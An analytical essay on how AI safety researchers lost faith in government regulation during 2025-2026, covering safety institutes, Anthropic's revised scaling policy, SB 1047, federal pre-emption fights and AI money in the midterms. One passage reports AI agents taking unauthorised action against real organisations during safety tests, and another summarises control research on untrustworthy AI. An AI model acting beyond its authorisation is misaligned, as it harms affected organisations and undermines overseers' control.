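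AISI has partly filled this gap, since it tests American models and publishes the results. When OpenAI and Anthropic released their main models in mid-2026, the accompanying safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. AISI's testing helps everyone, including Americans, but it depends on American companies choosing to give a foreign government access.

In the last week of June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected the act to let the centre do roughly what it does now, slightly better. The act would also make it harder for a future administration to close the centre.

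## How safety researchers revised their expectations

The safety institutes survived 2025, but researchers had mainly hoped that governments would go beyond testing models and impose binding rules on the companies that made them. From early 2025, a number of researchers wrote that they now thought this less likely, though they disagreed about which part of the hope had failed and what to do instead.

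The evidence for this change is thin. Most of it comes from essays and forum comments, many of them by the same few writers, and people who changed their minds had more reason to write than people who didn't. The letter that 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote in 2026 shows what they thought that year, but not what they had thought in 2024. Few people put numbers on their views, and the numbers can be hard to interpret. In 2023 a commenter on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* estimated that a strong international treaty would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. In March 2026 the commenter added a note disowning the estimate, but gave no new one and did not say whether they now thought a treaty more or less useful.

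### The first revisions

In late January 2025, before the Paris summit, somebody warned readers of an online forum for effective altruists that seven recent developments had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, and they have funded and staffed a lot of AI safety work.) Trump's presidency was only one of the seven. The others were:

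- signs that AI able to do most human work might be less than five years away;
- OpenAI's new method of getting better answers by letting a model reason for longer;
- the success of China's DeepSeek;
- enormous spending on data centres;
- the likelihood that companies would keep their best models to themselves;
- the disappearance of catastrophic risk from most news coverage of AI.

According to this writer, many people in AI governance had assumed that another Democratic administration was coming or had built their plans around one. The writer now expected little from work with Britain and the EU, because officials there were already scaling back their plans for fear of American retaliation. A national version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, also looked much less likely.

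The writer lost the most confidence in the assumptions that rules would arrive in time and that other countries would help. The writer still thought politicians might be willing to act. Trump had recently sounded worried about superintelligence, and the writer saw a reasonable chance of persuading him or people around him. The writer gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028, but those wins would help only if AI took longer to arrive. Much of this pessimism would have applied under any president, because a law that takes five years comes too late for a danger three years away.

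The Paris summit did more to weaken the belief in political will. One widely read commentator first tried to argue that the weak statement did not by itself end the hopes raised at Bletchley. The commentator retracted this in the published essay after seeing that the American delegation wanted nobody to mention existential risk and that Vance was telling other countries not to regulate.

In the same essay, the commentator also explained why company promises now looked weaker. The commentator thought such promises work only if there are few companies to hold responsible, those companies are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and a government is able and willing to step in if they break their word. Only the first condition still roughly held. Meta had shown that it would not cooperate, and without Biden's order or SB 1047 outsiders could not see enough. As for government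 intervention, the commentator had "less than no faith" in the Trump administration. On this argument, company promises had always depended on governments, though researchers had often described them as something to rely on until governments acted.

The commentator still thought that countries might start cooperating again, possibly in a hurry after a crisis, but that officials would then act without the information or expertise they could have been building up. One reader concluded more bluntly that safety plans should assume the US government will do almost nothing important until very late. Another asked whether to stop saving and spend the money on holidays. Most replies advised against it, and one pointed out that politicians and chief executives had only behaved as people in those jobs usually do.

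Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of the few people who publicly stated a clear view both before and after the turn. After Bletchley, he wrote that future summits should keep up the momentum and move towards binding commitments. After Paris, he gave up on the broad summits as a route to binding rules and proposed a narrower process on security risks, which still relied on governments.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a slower change in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. In 2023, he writes, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and were happy to let experts explain it, which gave the experts some freedom to attach their own proposals. He says politicians have since learned more, though less than they think, so they want much less of this help. If he is right, governments did not come to want to act once they noticed the danger, as the researchers' hope had assumed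 they would.

### Karnofsky and Anthropic

The best-documented change of view is that of Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop responsible scaling policies. He understood that a president's orders may not last, and in *We're not ready* (2023) he warned against a pause that rested on them. But METR's plan had assumed that a company whose models had become dangerous could press governments to limit every developer at once.

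In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the plan's language had been too optimistic. He said it had overestimated how much the world would learn about the risks from tests, how much political will there would be, or both. It had also overestimated how many policymakers would treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

Karnofsky gave the example of Anthropic, which in May 2025 switched on stronger safeguards against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this uncertainty a "grey zone" and expected companies to stay in it for a long time. Supporters of the 2024 plan had hoped that tests would create political will, but the tests had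 not given officials a clear result.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and spent about a year pushing to change its policy, which implied that the company would pause alone if it could not meet its own safety standards. He thought pausing alone would be a mistake in most circumstances, because when the danger was unclear, the rest of the world would probably see it as a false alarm. He said the main reason for the change was design flaws in the old policy, and that his doubts about regulation were not very recent. In a July 2025 interview, he said humanity was handling advanced AI about as badly as possible, but still gave it roughly even odds of avoiding disaster.

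In its own explanation, the company put more weight on politics. Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that, by the time its models reached the most dangerous levels, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help put safeguards in place. Some of those safeguards are beyond any single company. For instance, according to a RAND report, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic still thought government action was necessary and achievable, but concluded that it was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

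Governments' 2025 turn from AI safety to competitiveness is almost the opposite of what Matthew Barnett predicted in 2023, when he expected substantial regulation to come by default as the technology improved. His forecast runs to 2035, so it could still come true.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, identifies a collective action problem as Anthropic's justification for the new policy. Governments were supposed to solve this race dynamic, so the explanation is plausible, even though a company that wants to loosen a promise has an obvious reason to blame the political climate.

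Anthropic also counted some successes. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, much as Anthropic's own policy did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the two state laws had adopted the idea but called government action overall "nonzero but painfully slow at best". In August 2026 he led his policy round-up, *AI #179 Part 2*, with a new bill, the Frontier Act, which he had not yet had time to read in full.

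### A balance sheet from April 2026

The researcher who reconstructed the plan of mid-2024 did so in order to ask whether it had failed. They had also helped to write METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, so part of the failure was their own. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), the researcher defined losing as passing the point after which disaster is likely and mostly out of the safety community's control. They answered no, but found it striking that the question now seemed worth asking. They gave five reasons for having become more pessimistic:

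- **Company promises** seem unlikely to hold. Most other developers wrote weaker policies than Anthropic's, xAI has plausibly broken its own already, and Anthropic has loosened the original.
- **AI progress** is fast enough that nobody can rule out nearly complete automation of programming by 2028.
- **Ambitious technical research**, such as attempts to work out in detail what happens inside a model, has mostly not paid off.
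- **Anthropic** now employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so if the company is wrong about something important, few independent people are left to make up for it.
- **The US administration** openly opposes "AI safety" and has undone many earlier measures.

The US administration comes last, which does seem to reflect how the researcher thought about it. In *Have we already lost?*, they began the list of what had gone wrong with the failure of their own governance plans, and blamed their naivety in 2024 for some of it. They again put politics in Washington and abroad at the end. They dated their political pessimism to election night in November 2024, when they decided that AI governance was now "on hard mode". The repeal of Biden's order and the Paris summit confirmed this view but did not cause it.

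The researcher complained that the administration had revoked or opposed most of the domestic policies they had thought promising, and had made international cooperation much less likely by antagonising its allies. Some senior officials also believed that the whole field of AI safety was a plot by Anthropic to get the government to write rules in its favour, an idea the researcher found absurd.

Against this they set seven reasons for hope. The first two were silver linings, the next three had survived from 2024, and the last two were new:

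- Fast progress has made the dangers concrete. Anthropic, for instance, kept its Mythos model from the public because people could use it to exploit flaws in software, and people reason better about a case like that than about a theory.
- American hostility has made European governments more independent. They sent troops to Greenland to defend it against the United States, which would have been unthinkable in 2024, so they might also act against a dangerous American AI project.
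- Almost nobody in AI companies or governments wants to die, and most would oppose anyone who knowingly launched a misaligned superintelligence.
- The American public remains very sceptical of AI and big technology companies, although mostly because of jobs and electricity.
- Most government safety institutes and company safety teams still exist, and many have grown.
- Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, so plans that depend on a careful company in the lead look more realistic.
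- Improvised methods of aligning and controlling AI have kept working for longer than some people expected.

Readers challenged several of the researcher's claims. One pointed out that the Greenland force numbered about 200 and could not have defended anything. Another asked what a European leader could do to slow Anthropic down, and suggested that the Netherlands had more leverage than most countries because it supplies the machines that Taiwan uses to make advanced chips. A third thought Elon Musk was much closer to welcoming AI as humanity's successor than the researcher had suggested.

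Later events have weakened the hope about improvised methods the most. The researcher wrote in April 2026 that nobody had seen AI systems deliberately sabotage a company's work or coherently pursue goals of their own. Later that year, AI agents took unauthorised action against real organisations during safety tests. These incidents suggest that the methods were less reliable than they seemed, although no model was plotting against its makers.

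Other readers thought the safety community was partly to blame for its political position. One objected to the researcher calling the administration stupid and corrupt, because nobody can solve a national problem if half the voters think they are hated. The same reader thought that if Anthropic had publicly taken up the issue when researchers found racial bias in leading models, and had fixed its own models, conservatives might have trusted it enough to defend it later against the Pentagon. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* went further and said the movement had achieved the opposite of its goals by helping to start an arms race, but still saw merit in slowing AI down because it would leave more time to respond to smaller disasters.

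### What people turned to instead

A short forum comment after the Paris summit made the case for moving from policy to technical work. It noted that in 2023 governments were starting to take AI risk seriously, while researchers outside the leading companies could hardly get good models to study. By 2025 governance looked bleak, but anyone could download a capable model. In later discussions, others replied that the most worrying behaviour does not appear in small models, and that outsiders risk repeating companies' unpublished work.

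Technical researchers also began to plan for a world with little political will for AI safety. For example, in January 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published *Ten people on the inside*. It describes a rushed company that pays lip service to safety and employs just ten people who are really worried about misalignment. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and can use only measures that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way, because their colleagues will remove anything that does. Shlegeris thought ten such people could still reduce the danger substantially, and wanted outside researchers to develop such methods for them.

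Several readers thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One said that almost every useful safety measure makes someone's work harder, and guessed that the ten employees in his scenario would get about 0.3% of the computing power. Another noted that a company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble. Shlegeris was already a technical researcher, and he was writing more about political will inside companies than in governments, so his essay shows people planning for less support, not changing careers.

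His colleague Ryan Greenblatt later ranked the options by how much political will they need, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years to work on safety. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Plan A depends on every premise of the original hope, including the one about rivals abroad, while Plans C and D need nothing from governments.

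In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published its own Plan A, a road map for governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a wish list, not a prediction.

Others went to work inside the companies. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith followed in November, leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work where he had been since 2019. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. These moves would fit a loss of faith in governments, but both men may have had other reasons, and Karnofsky's interest in company policies predated the political change.

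In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet accepted that the Paris summit was a setback but suggested that Britain and the EU could form an "AI risk management bloc" and compete on safety. They found the first drafts of the EU's code of practice promising, and they interpreted Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement as a willingness to defend what it had started at Bletchley. That interpretation was generous, since Britain went on to delay its AI bill to stay in step with Washington. They also suggested splitting future summits into one track for the most advanced AI and another for AI's public benefits, or setting up a new forum if that failed. As a precedent, they cited the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where governments met to share knowledge about civilian uses and ended up with a forum that could also discuss the dangers.

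Campos and Touzet saw promise in the countries that the January forum post had dismissed. The EU kept its duties for makers of general-purpose models, which supports their view, but Britain's delay supports the post's.

The fullest advice for people who stayed in policy came from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone argues that political interest in AI safety comes and goes, so policy specialists should do three things at once. They should try to raise interest by giving better arguments to officials, or to the public, who may then put pressure on officials. They should look for policies that reduce AI risks and also serve something the government already wants. And they should draft rules that are politically impossible now, so they are ready when an accident or a startling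 new model changes the political mood.

Whittlestone's examples of overlapping goals were AI that speeds up vaccine development, government teams that can test and understand new models, and preparation for emergencies such as AI-assisted attacks on power or water systems. She insisted that the overlap must be genuine and warned against passing off safety policies as something else. None of these policies would hold back a developer, so a government focused on competitiveness can accept them. They preserve expertise until political will returns, and the British institute's growth suggests that this can work. She also expected that interest in safety might rise soon, perhaps because of a striking new capability, and American officials did become more worried in 2026 when they saw what Mythos could do.

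Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a campaign group, thought most policy organisations had misdiagnosed the problem. They worried about seeming respectable, as if they had to win over people who already knew the arguments. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, most politicians and voters had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. His group advertised to the public and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. That is a high rate for a subject that many experts considered too strange to raise, though politicians risk little by supporting a campaign before there is a bill to vote on.

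Some doubted that public pressure would help. One forum writer thought the public would not mobilise until some event broke up the existing political alliances, most likely mass job losses. Another feared that acting on voters' actual wishes about AI would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, or might make useful laws harder to pass later.

### People who did not revise

Some people had expected so little that the events of 2025 did not change their expectations. When Anthropic loosened its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes his remark, and a reader there asked where he had called the policy empty in advance. The question is fair, because people easily misremember how sceptical they were. Yudkowsky was talking about company promises, but in 2024 MIRI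 had already described its own work on government agreements as very unlikely to succeed.

Others were less pessimistic. One person replied that it was an overstatement to say governance looked bleak. They agreed that strong agreements including both the United States and China looked unlikely, as did meaningful national regulation in America, but argued that people could still improve companies' policies or prepare for a warning shot regardless of who was president.

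Some people kept working for governments. Christiano, who in 2023 had counted on international coordination to regulate AI, was still running AI safety work at the American testing centre in July 2026. An insider at its British counterpart wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased because good results had earned the institute more freedom, and that it was an especially good time for technical people to join because the public and official conversation about AI was shifting. The piece is partly a recruitment pitch, but its account fits the institute's growing output.

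Finally, some commentators had never wanted governments to put safety first. Mark MacCarthy had welcomed the Paris summit because he hoped it would end official talk of extinction. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, that humanity might have lost control of technology 50,000 years ago. Given that view, he is unlikely to have expected governments to take control of AI in 2023. He did offer some hope for a deal between the US and China, saying that Trump might be the most dovish president on China that America would have for quite some time.

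## Explanations for weak government restraint

Researchers who lost faith in governments in 2025 disagreed about why governments had turned away from AI safety. If Trump's election was the whole cause, another election could reverse the turn. If governments hold back from regulating AI because it brings in so much money, changing leaders may not help much.

### Five explanations and a simpler one

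Political scientists and economists had explained weak regulation long before anyone worried about frontier developers. Five of their explanations could apply here.

**Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.** The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $50 million each and be worth $10 to each of 39 million Californians. Its benefits would total $390 million and its costs $250 million, so it ought to pass. But hardly anyone would campaign over $10, while each developer would spend a few million on lobbyists to save $50 million. If Olson is right, the industry should outspend its opponents and usually win, especially when the issue gets little public attention.

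**Regulatory capture.** In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because they can shape it to keep competitors out. Vance made a version of this argument in Paris. It implies that the biggest developers should support rules that smaller ones can't afford, so their opposition to such rules would be evidence against it.

**Rivalry between countries.** In 1950, the international relations scholar John Herz described the "security dilemma", in which a country that arms itself for safety makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. Firms race in a similar way, but a government can step in between them. If this explanation is right, we would expect officials of every party to resist limits on their own country's developers, and to resist them more when a foreign rival is close behind.

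**Dependence on investment.** Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that companies can get their way without lobbying, because politicians need jobs, tax revenue and healthy share prices, and these suffer when a rule scares investors. If he is right, governments whose economies earn the most from AI will probably restrain it the least.

**Lack of expertise and speed.** Gary Marchant, a law professor, calls the growing gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". Legislatures take years to pass laws, and people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them than in government. If this is the main obstacle, we would expect bills to be late or badly drafted, and governments to pass workable bills when they have them.

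The simpler rival explanation is that the people in charge changed. If so, restraint should have grown until January 2025 and collapsed afterwards, and the two American parties should have been on opposite sides.

### The veto of SB 1047

California came close to a binding rule on catastrophic risk in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have needed to be able to turn off models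 they controlled, and the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. By 29 August both houses had approved the final version, the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly's 48 votes were six short.

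In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to depend on how people use a system. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Few people believed Newsom's first objection, that the bill left out small companies. Mowshowitz pointed out that only weeks earlier Newsom had worried about its "chilling effect" on them. He suggested three likelier reasons for the veto: fear of harming the industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's hopes of becoming president. Mowshowitz could find only one person, Dean Ball, who took even some of Newsom's words at face value. Newsom's later conduct supports the sceptics. On 29 September 2025, exactly a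 year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder law that also applies only to developers of very large models.

Two of the explanations, slowness and a change of party, can't account for the veto. The legislature had passed a detailed bill in under seven months, and Democrats held the governorship, both houses of the legislature and the White House. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill.

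Stigler's theory of regulatory capture also fits the evidence poorly. The bill spared small companies and burdened the largest, the kind of rule a dominant firm might welcome, yet OpenAI opposed it. So did the state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), which called the bill's restrictions unworkable. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up, supported it.

Olson's and Lindblom's theories fit the evidence better. A few companies faced the costs and fought hard, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But both theories still have to explain why three-quarters of the state Senate voted for the bill, and why California and New York, which have more to lose than most states, were the first two to regulate frontier developers. Dependence on AI companies may do more to weaken AI laws than to prevent them.

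Newsom didn't mention China or any other foreign rival. He referred to guarding against "demonstrable risks", a phrase Trump's commerce secretary used nine months later to describe the job of the renamed testing centre.

### The fight over state laws

Federal pre-emption means using US national law or power to override state AI laws. Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier developers, so pre-emption would have removed much of the restraint on them that Americans could hope for.

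In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted against the bill, which would have defeated it. This closely fits Olson's theory, since a small interested group got what it wanted in a thousand-page text that few members had read.

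The proposed ban on state AI laws failed once it drew public attention. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, as did child safety campaigners and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was far too blunt. Republican senators tried a five-year compromise, but it collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from the bill.

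That vote exaggerates the opposition, because by then the ban was doomed and even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted to remove it. Still, its supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win, and they could not hold their own party together. If rivalry between countries were as powerful a motive as officials claimed, it should have had more influence here. Olson's defenders could answer that the winning side was not a diffuse public, since governors and attorneys general are organised and were defending their own powers. That is a fair answer, but the theory is hard to refute if its defenders can count whoever wins as the organised side.

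In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed. NOTUS attributes both defeats to opposition from both parties.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, had pushed for the order. The order is the best evidence for capture in its looser sense, in which officials come to see policy as the industry does, and also that it matters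 who holds office.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal step towards pre-emption since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, though she first got legislators to agree to bring it closer to California's law.

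Congress was no more willing to help. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its freeze on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes what the bill offered in exchange, an audit twice a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The audits would have been a stronger requirement than anything in Biden's order. But a safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. The two sides were still fighting at the end of November.

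American law makes it easier to block a change than to make one. Advocates of national AI rules repeatedly failed to pass any, and the companies' allies repeatedly failed to remove state laws through federal pre-emption. The difficulty of passing laws had helped developers when they opposed SB 1047.

### Campaign money in 2026

Spending on the 2026 midterm elections provides data for testing Olson's theory. Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

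The larger network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single national standard, while the other, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's biggest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave another $25 million. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

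By late June, groups favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million and groups favouring faster innovation $22 million, according to Transformer figures published by Fortune (2026). Olson, however, would lead one to expect the industry to far outspend the safety side. But the safety side was hardly a diffuse public. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU (2026)). Anthropic stipulated that its donations not be spent on elections, though a gift for one purpose can free other money for another. Amodei gave $1 million himself.

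The fight was therefore largely between AI companies and investors who disagreed about rules. The Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC backed by tech workers, is a better measure of what unorganised people can raise. In July it had nearly $400,000 in hand, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), a little over 1% of what the pro-AI super PAC held. That comparison seems to support Olson's argument.

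Spending did not reliably get either side the result it wanted. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks put about $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries into a single contest, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran. By Sataua's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry still faced a nominee who supported regulation.

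Leading the Future still had a good record in the primaries, where 25 of its 28 candidates had won by the time CNBC counted. Such win rates are weak evidence of influence, because giving money to people who will win anyway may earn their goodwill but doesn't change who sits in Congress. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

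By autumn, the AI groups had become reluctant to spend on close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was a Senate race in South Carolina, where two pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

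The money may have had an effect that these results don't show. A state legislator who watched millions of dollars go into defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody can count bills that were never written. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that the industry's losses in November have weakened that power. The same could be true of AI.

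### Wide support, low priority

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans said they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Because the question included this tradeoff, the result is more informative than if it had only asked whether people want AI to be safe.

However, people can favour something in a poll without voting on it. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign. When it did move voters, the subject was usually data centres, the huge buildings of computers that AI needs. Voters worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped shape important races.

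A British experiment also suggests that the risk of human extinction motivates people less than some other harms from AI. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured how willing they then were to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. People in other countries may respond differently, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than changing a vote. Still, it is hard to make politicians fear losing office over extinction risk.

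This pattern fits Olson's theory better than the claim that voters agree with the industry. It also fits the findings of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), who compared policy outcomes on 1,779 questions with what Americans wanted. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy once they accounted for rich people and organised interests. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on about nine questions in ten, so ordinary people often get what they want. On frontier AI, however, ordinary people mostly haven't got what they want from the federal government.

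Public anger about data centres might slow AI more than safety laws have so far, since developers need the buildings. But it would be a crude restraint, because a company that can't build in one county may build in another, or abroad, and blocking a site doesn't show whether models trained elsewhere are dangerous.

### Which causes are likely to last

Weak government restraint probably had several causes, and a handful of cases is too few to separate them cleanly. Some of these causes could go away much more easily than others.

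| Cause | What would weaken it | How lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Change of party and personnel | An election, or a change of mind by those in office | Easily reversible |
| Lack of expertise and speed | Staff, money and standing powers to act | Reversible, unless AI advances faster than governments learn |
| Capture | New officials, though a law that froze state rules would outlast them | Mostly reversible |
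| Concentrated benefits, diffuse costs | An event that makes voters care, or well-funded groups on the other side | Lasting in quiet times |
| Rivalry between countries | A checkable agreement, or a rival falling far behind | Lasting |
| Dependence on AI investment | AI becoming a smaller part of the economy | Lasting, and stronger as spending grows |

The change of personnel best explains why policy shifted so sharply in Washington, where Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day. It doesn't explain Newsom's veto, or why Britain's Labour government put off its own bill despite a large majority. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which will test this explanation again. Even if they agree on a safety law, Trump can veto it until January 2029, and they would need two-thirds of each house to override him.

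Lack of expertise seems to be the weakest explanation. Britain has the best-staffed safety institute in the world but no binding law on frontier models, and in June 2026 American officials blocked Anthropic's models within days of becoming alarmed. Uncertainty about the danger matters more. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which tests neither establish a serious risk nor rule it out, which gives reluctant politicians a defensible reason to wait.

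Olson's explanation still leaves some hope for regulation. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that rules with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits do pass, but usually after a scandal or because someone makes a career of the cause. American car safety laws followed Ralph Nader's campaign in the 1960s. The 99 to 1 vote and the losses of 2026 suggest that AI companies also do much better when nobody is paying attention. The hope that governments would act therefore depended partly on sustained attention, which faded after 2023.

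Dependence on investment is the most worrying cause for anyone who expected governments to restrain AI by default. Barnett forecast that governments would respond more as AI became more important, but Lindblom's argument implies that responding would also become harder. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and Smith and her co-authors link the fall partly to the election result. Investors had other worries, such as how companies would pay for their data centres, so the whole fall can't be attributed to regulation. It will be good evidence for Lindblom's argument if the new majority stops talking about AI rules because markets are falling, and evidence against applying it to AI if they pass strict rules anyway.

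Rivalry between countries will probably last, but it explains less of governments' weak restraint in 2025 than officials implied in their speeches. Officials who said they could not risk losing months to China also let Nvidia sell it powerful chips.

### Whether the warnings fed the race

Some critics partly blame the people who warned about AI. They argue that warning that a technology could overpower humanity also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and that ambitious people and governments focus on the power rather than the danger.

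The history of the companies gives this argument some support, because people worried about AI repeatedly helped create new competitors. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with the technology. People who left OpenAI over safety then founded Anthropic, which became one of its strongest competitors.

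National security arguments also favoured speed. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that the United States must build it before China. He took the risk of losing control of it seriously, and considered a healthy American lead the best protection. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans.

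The best reply to the claim that warnings about extinction caused the AI race is that the race had enough other causes. ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that people would pay for these systems. Most of the money since then has come from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, which would probably have pursued the new market even if nobody had written about extinction. Governments also had economic reasons. In Paris, Vance talked about jobs and power plants, and Macron talked about investment. The warnings may have led people to found some companies earlier, but it is much harder to show that they caused the political turn of 2025.

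A second reply is that campaigners could not ask for unusual rules without explaining the unusual danger. Their warnings also helped bring about the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes.

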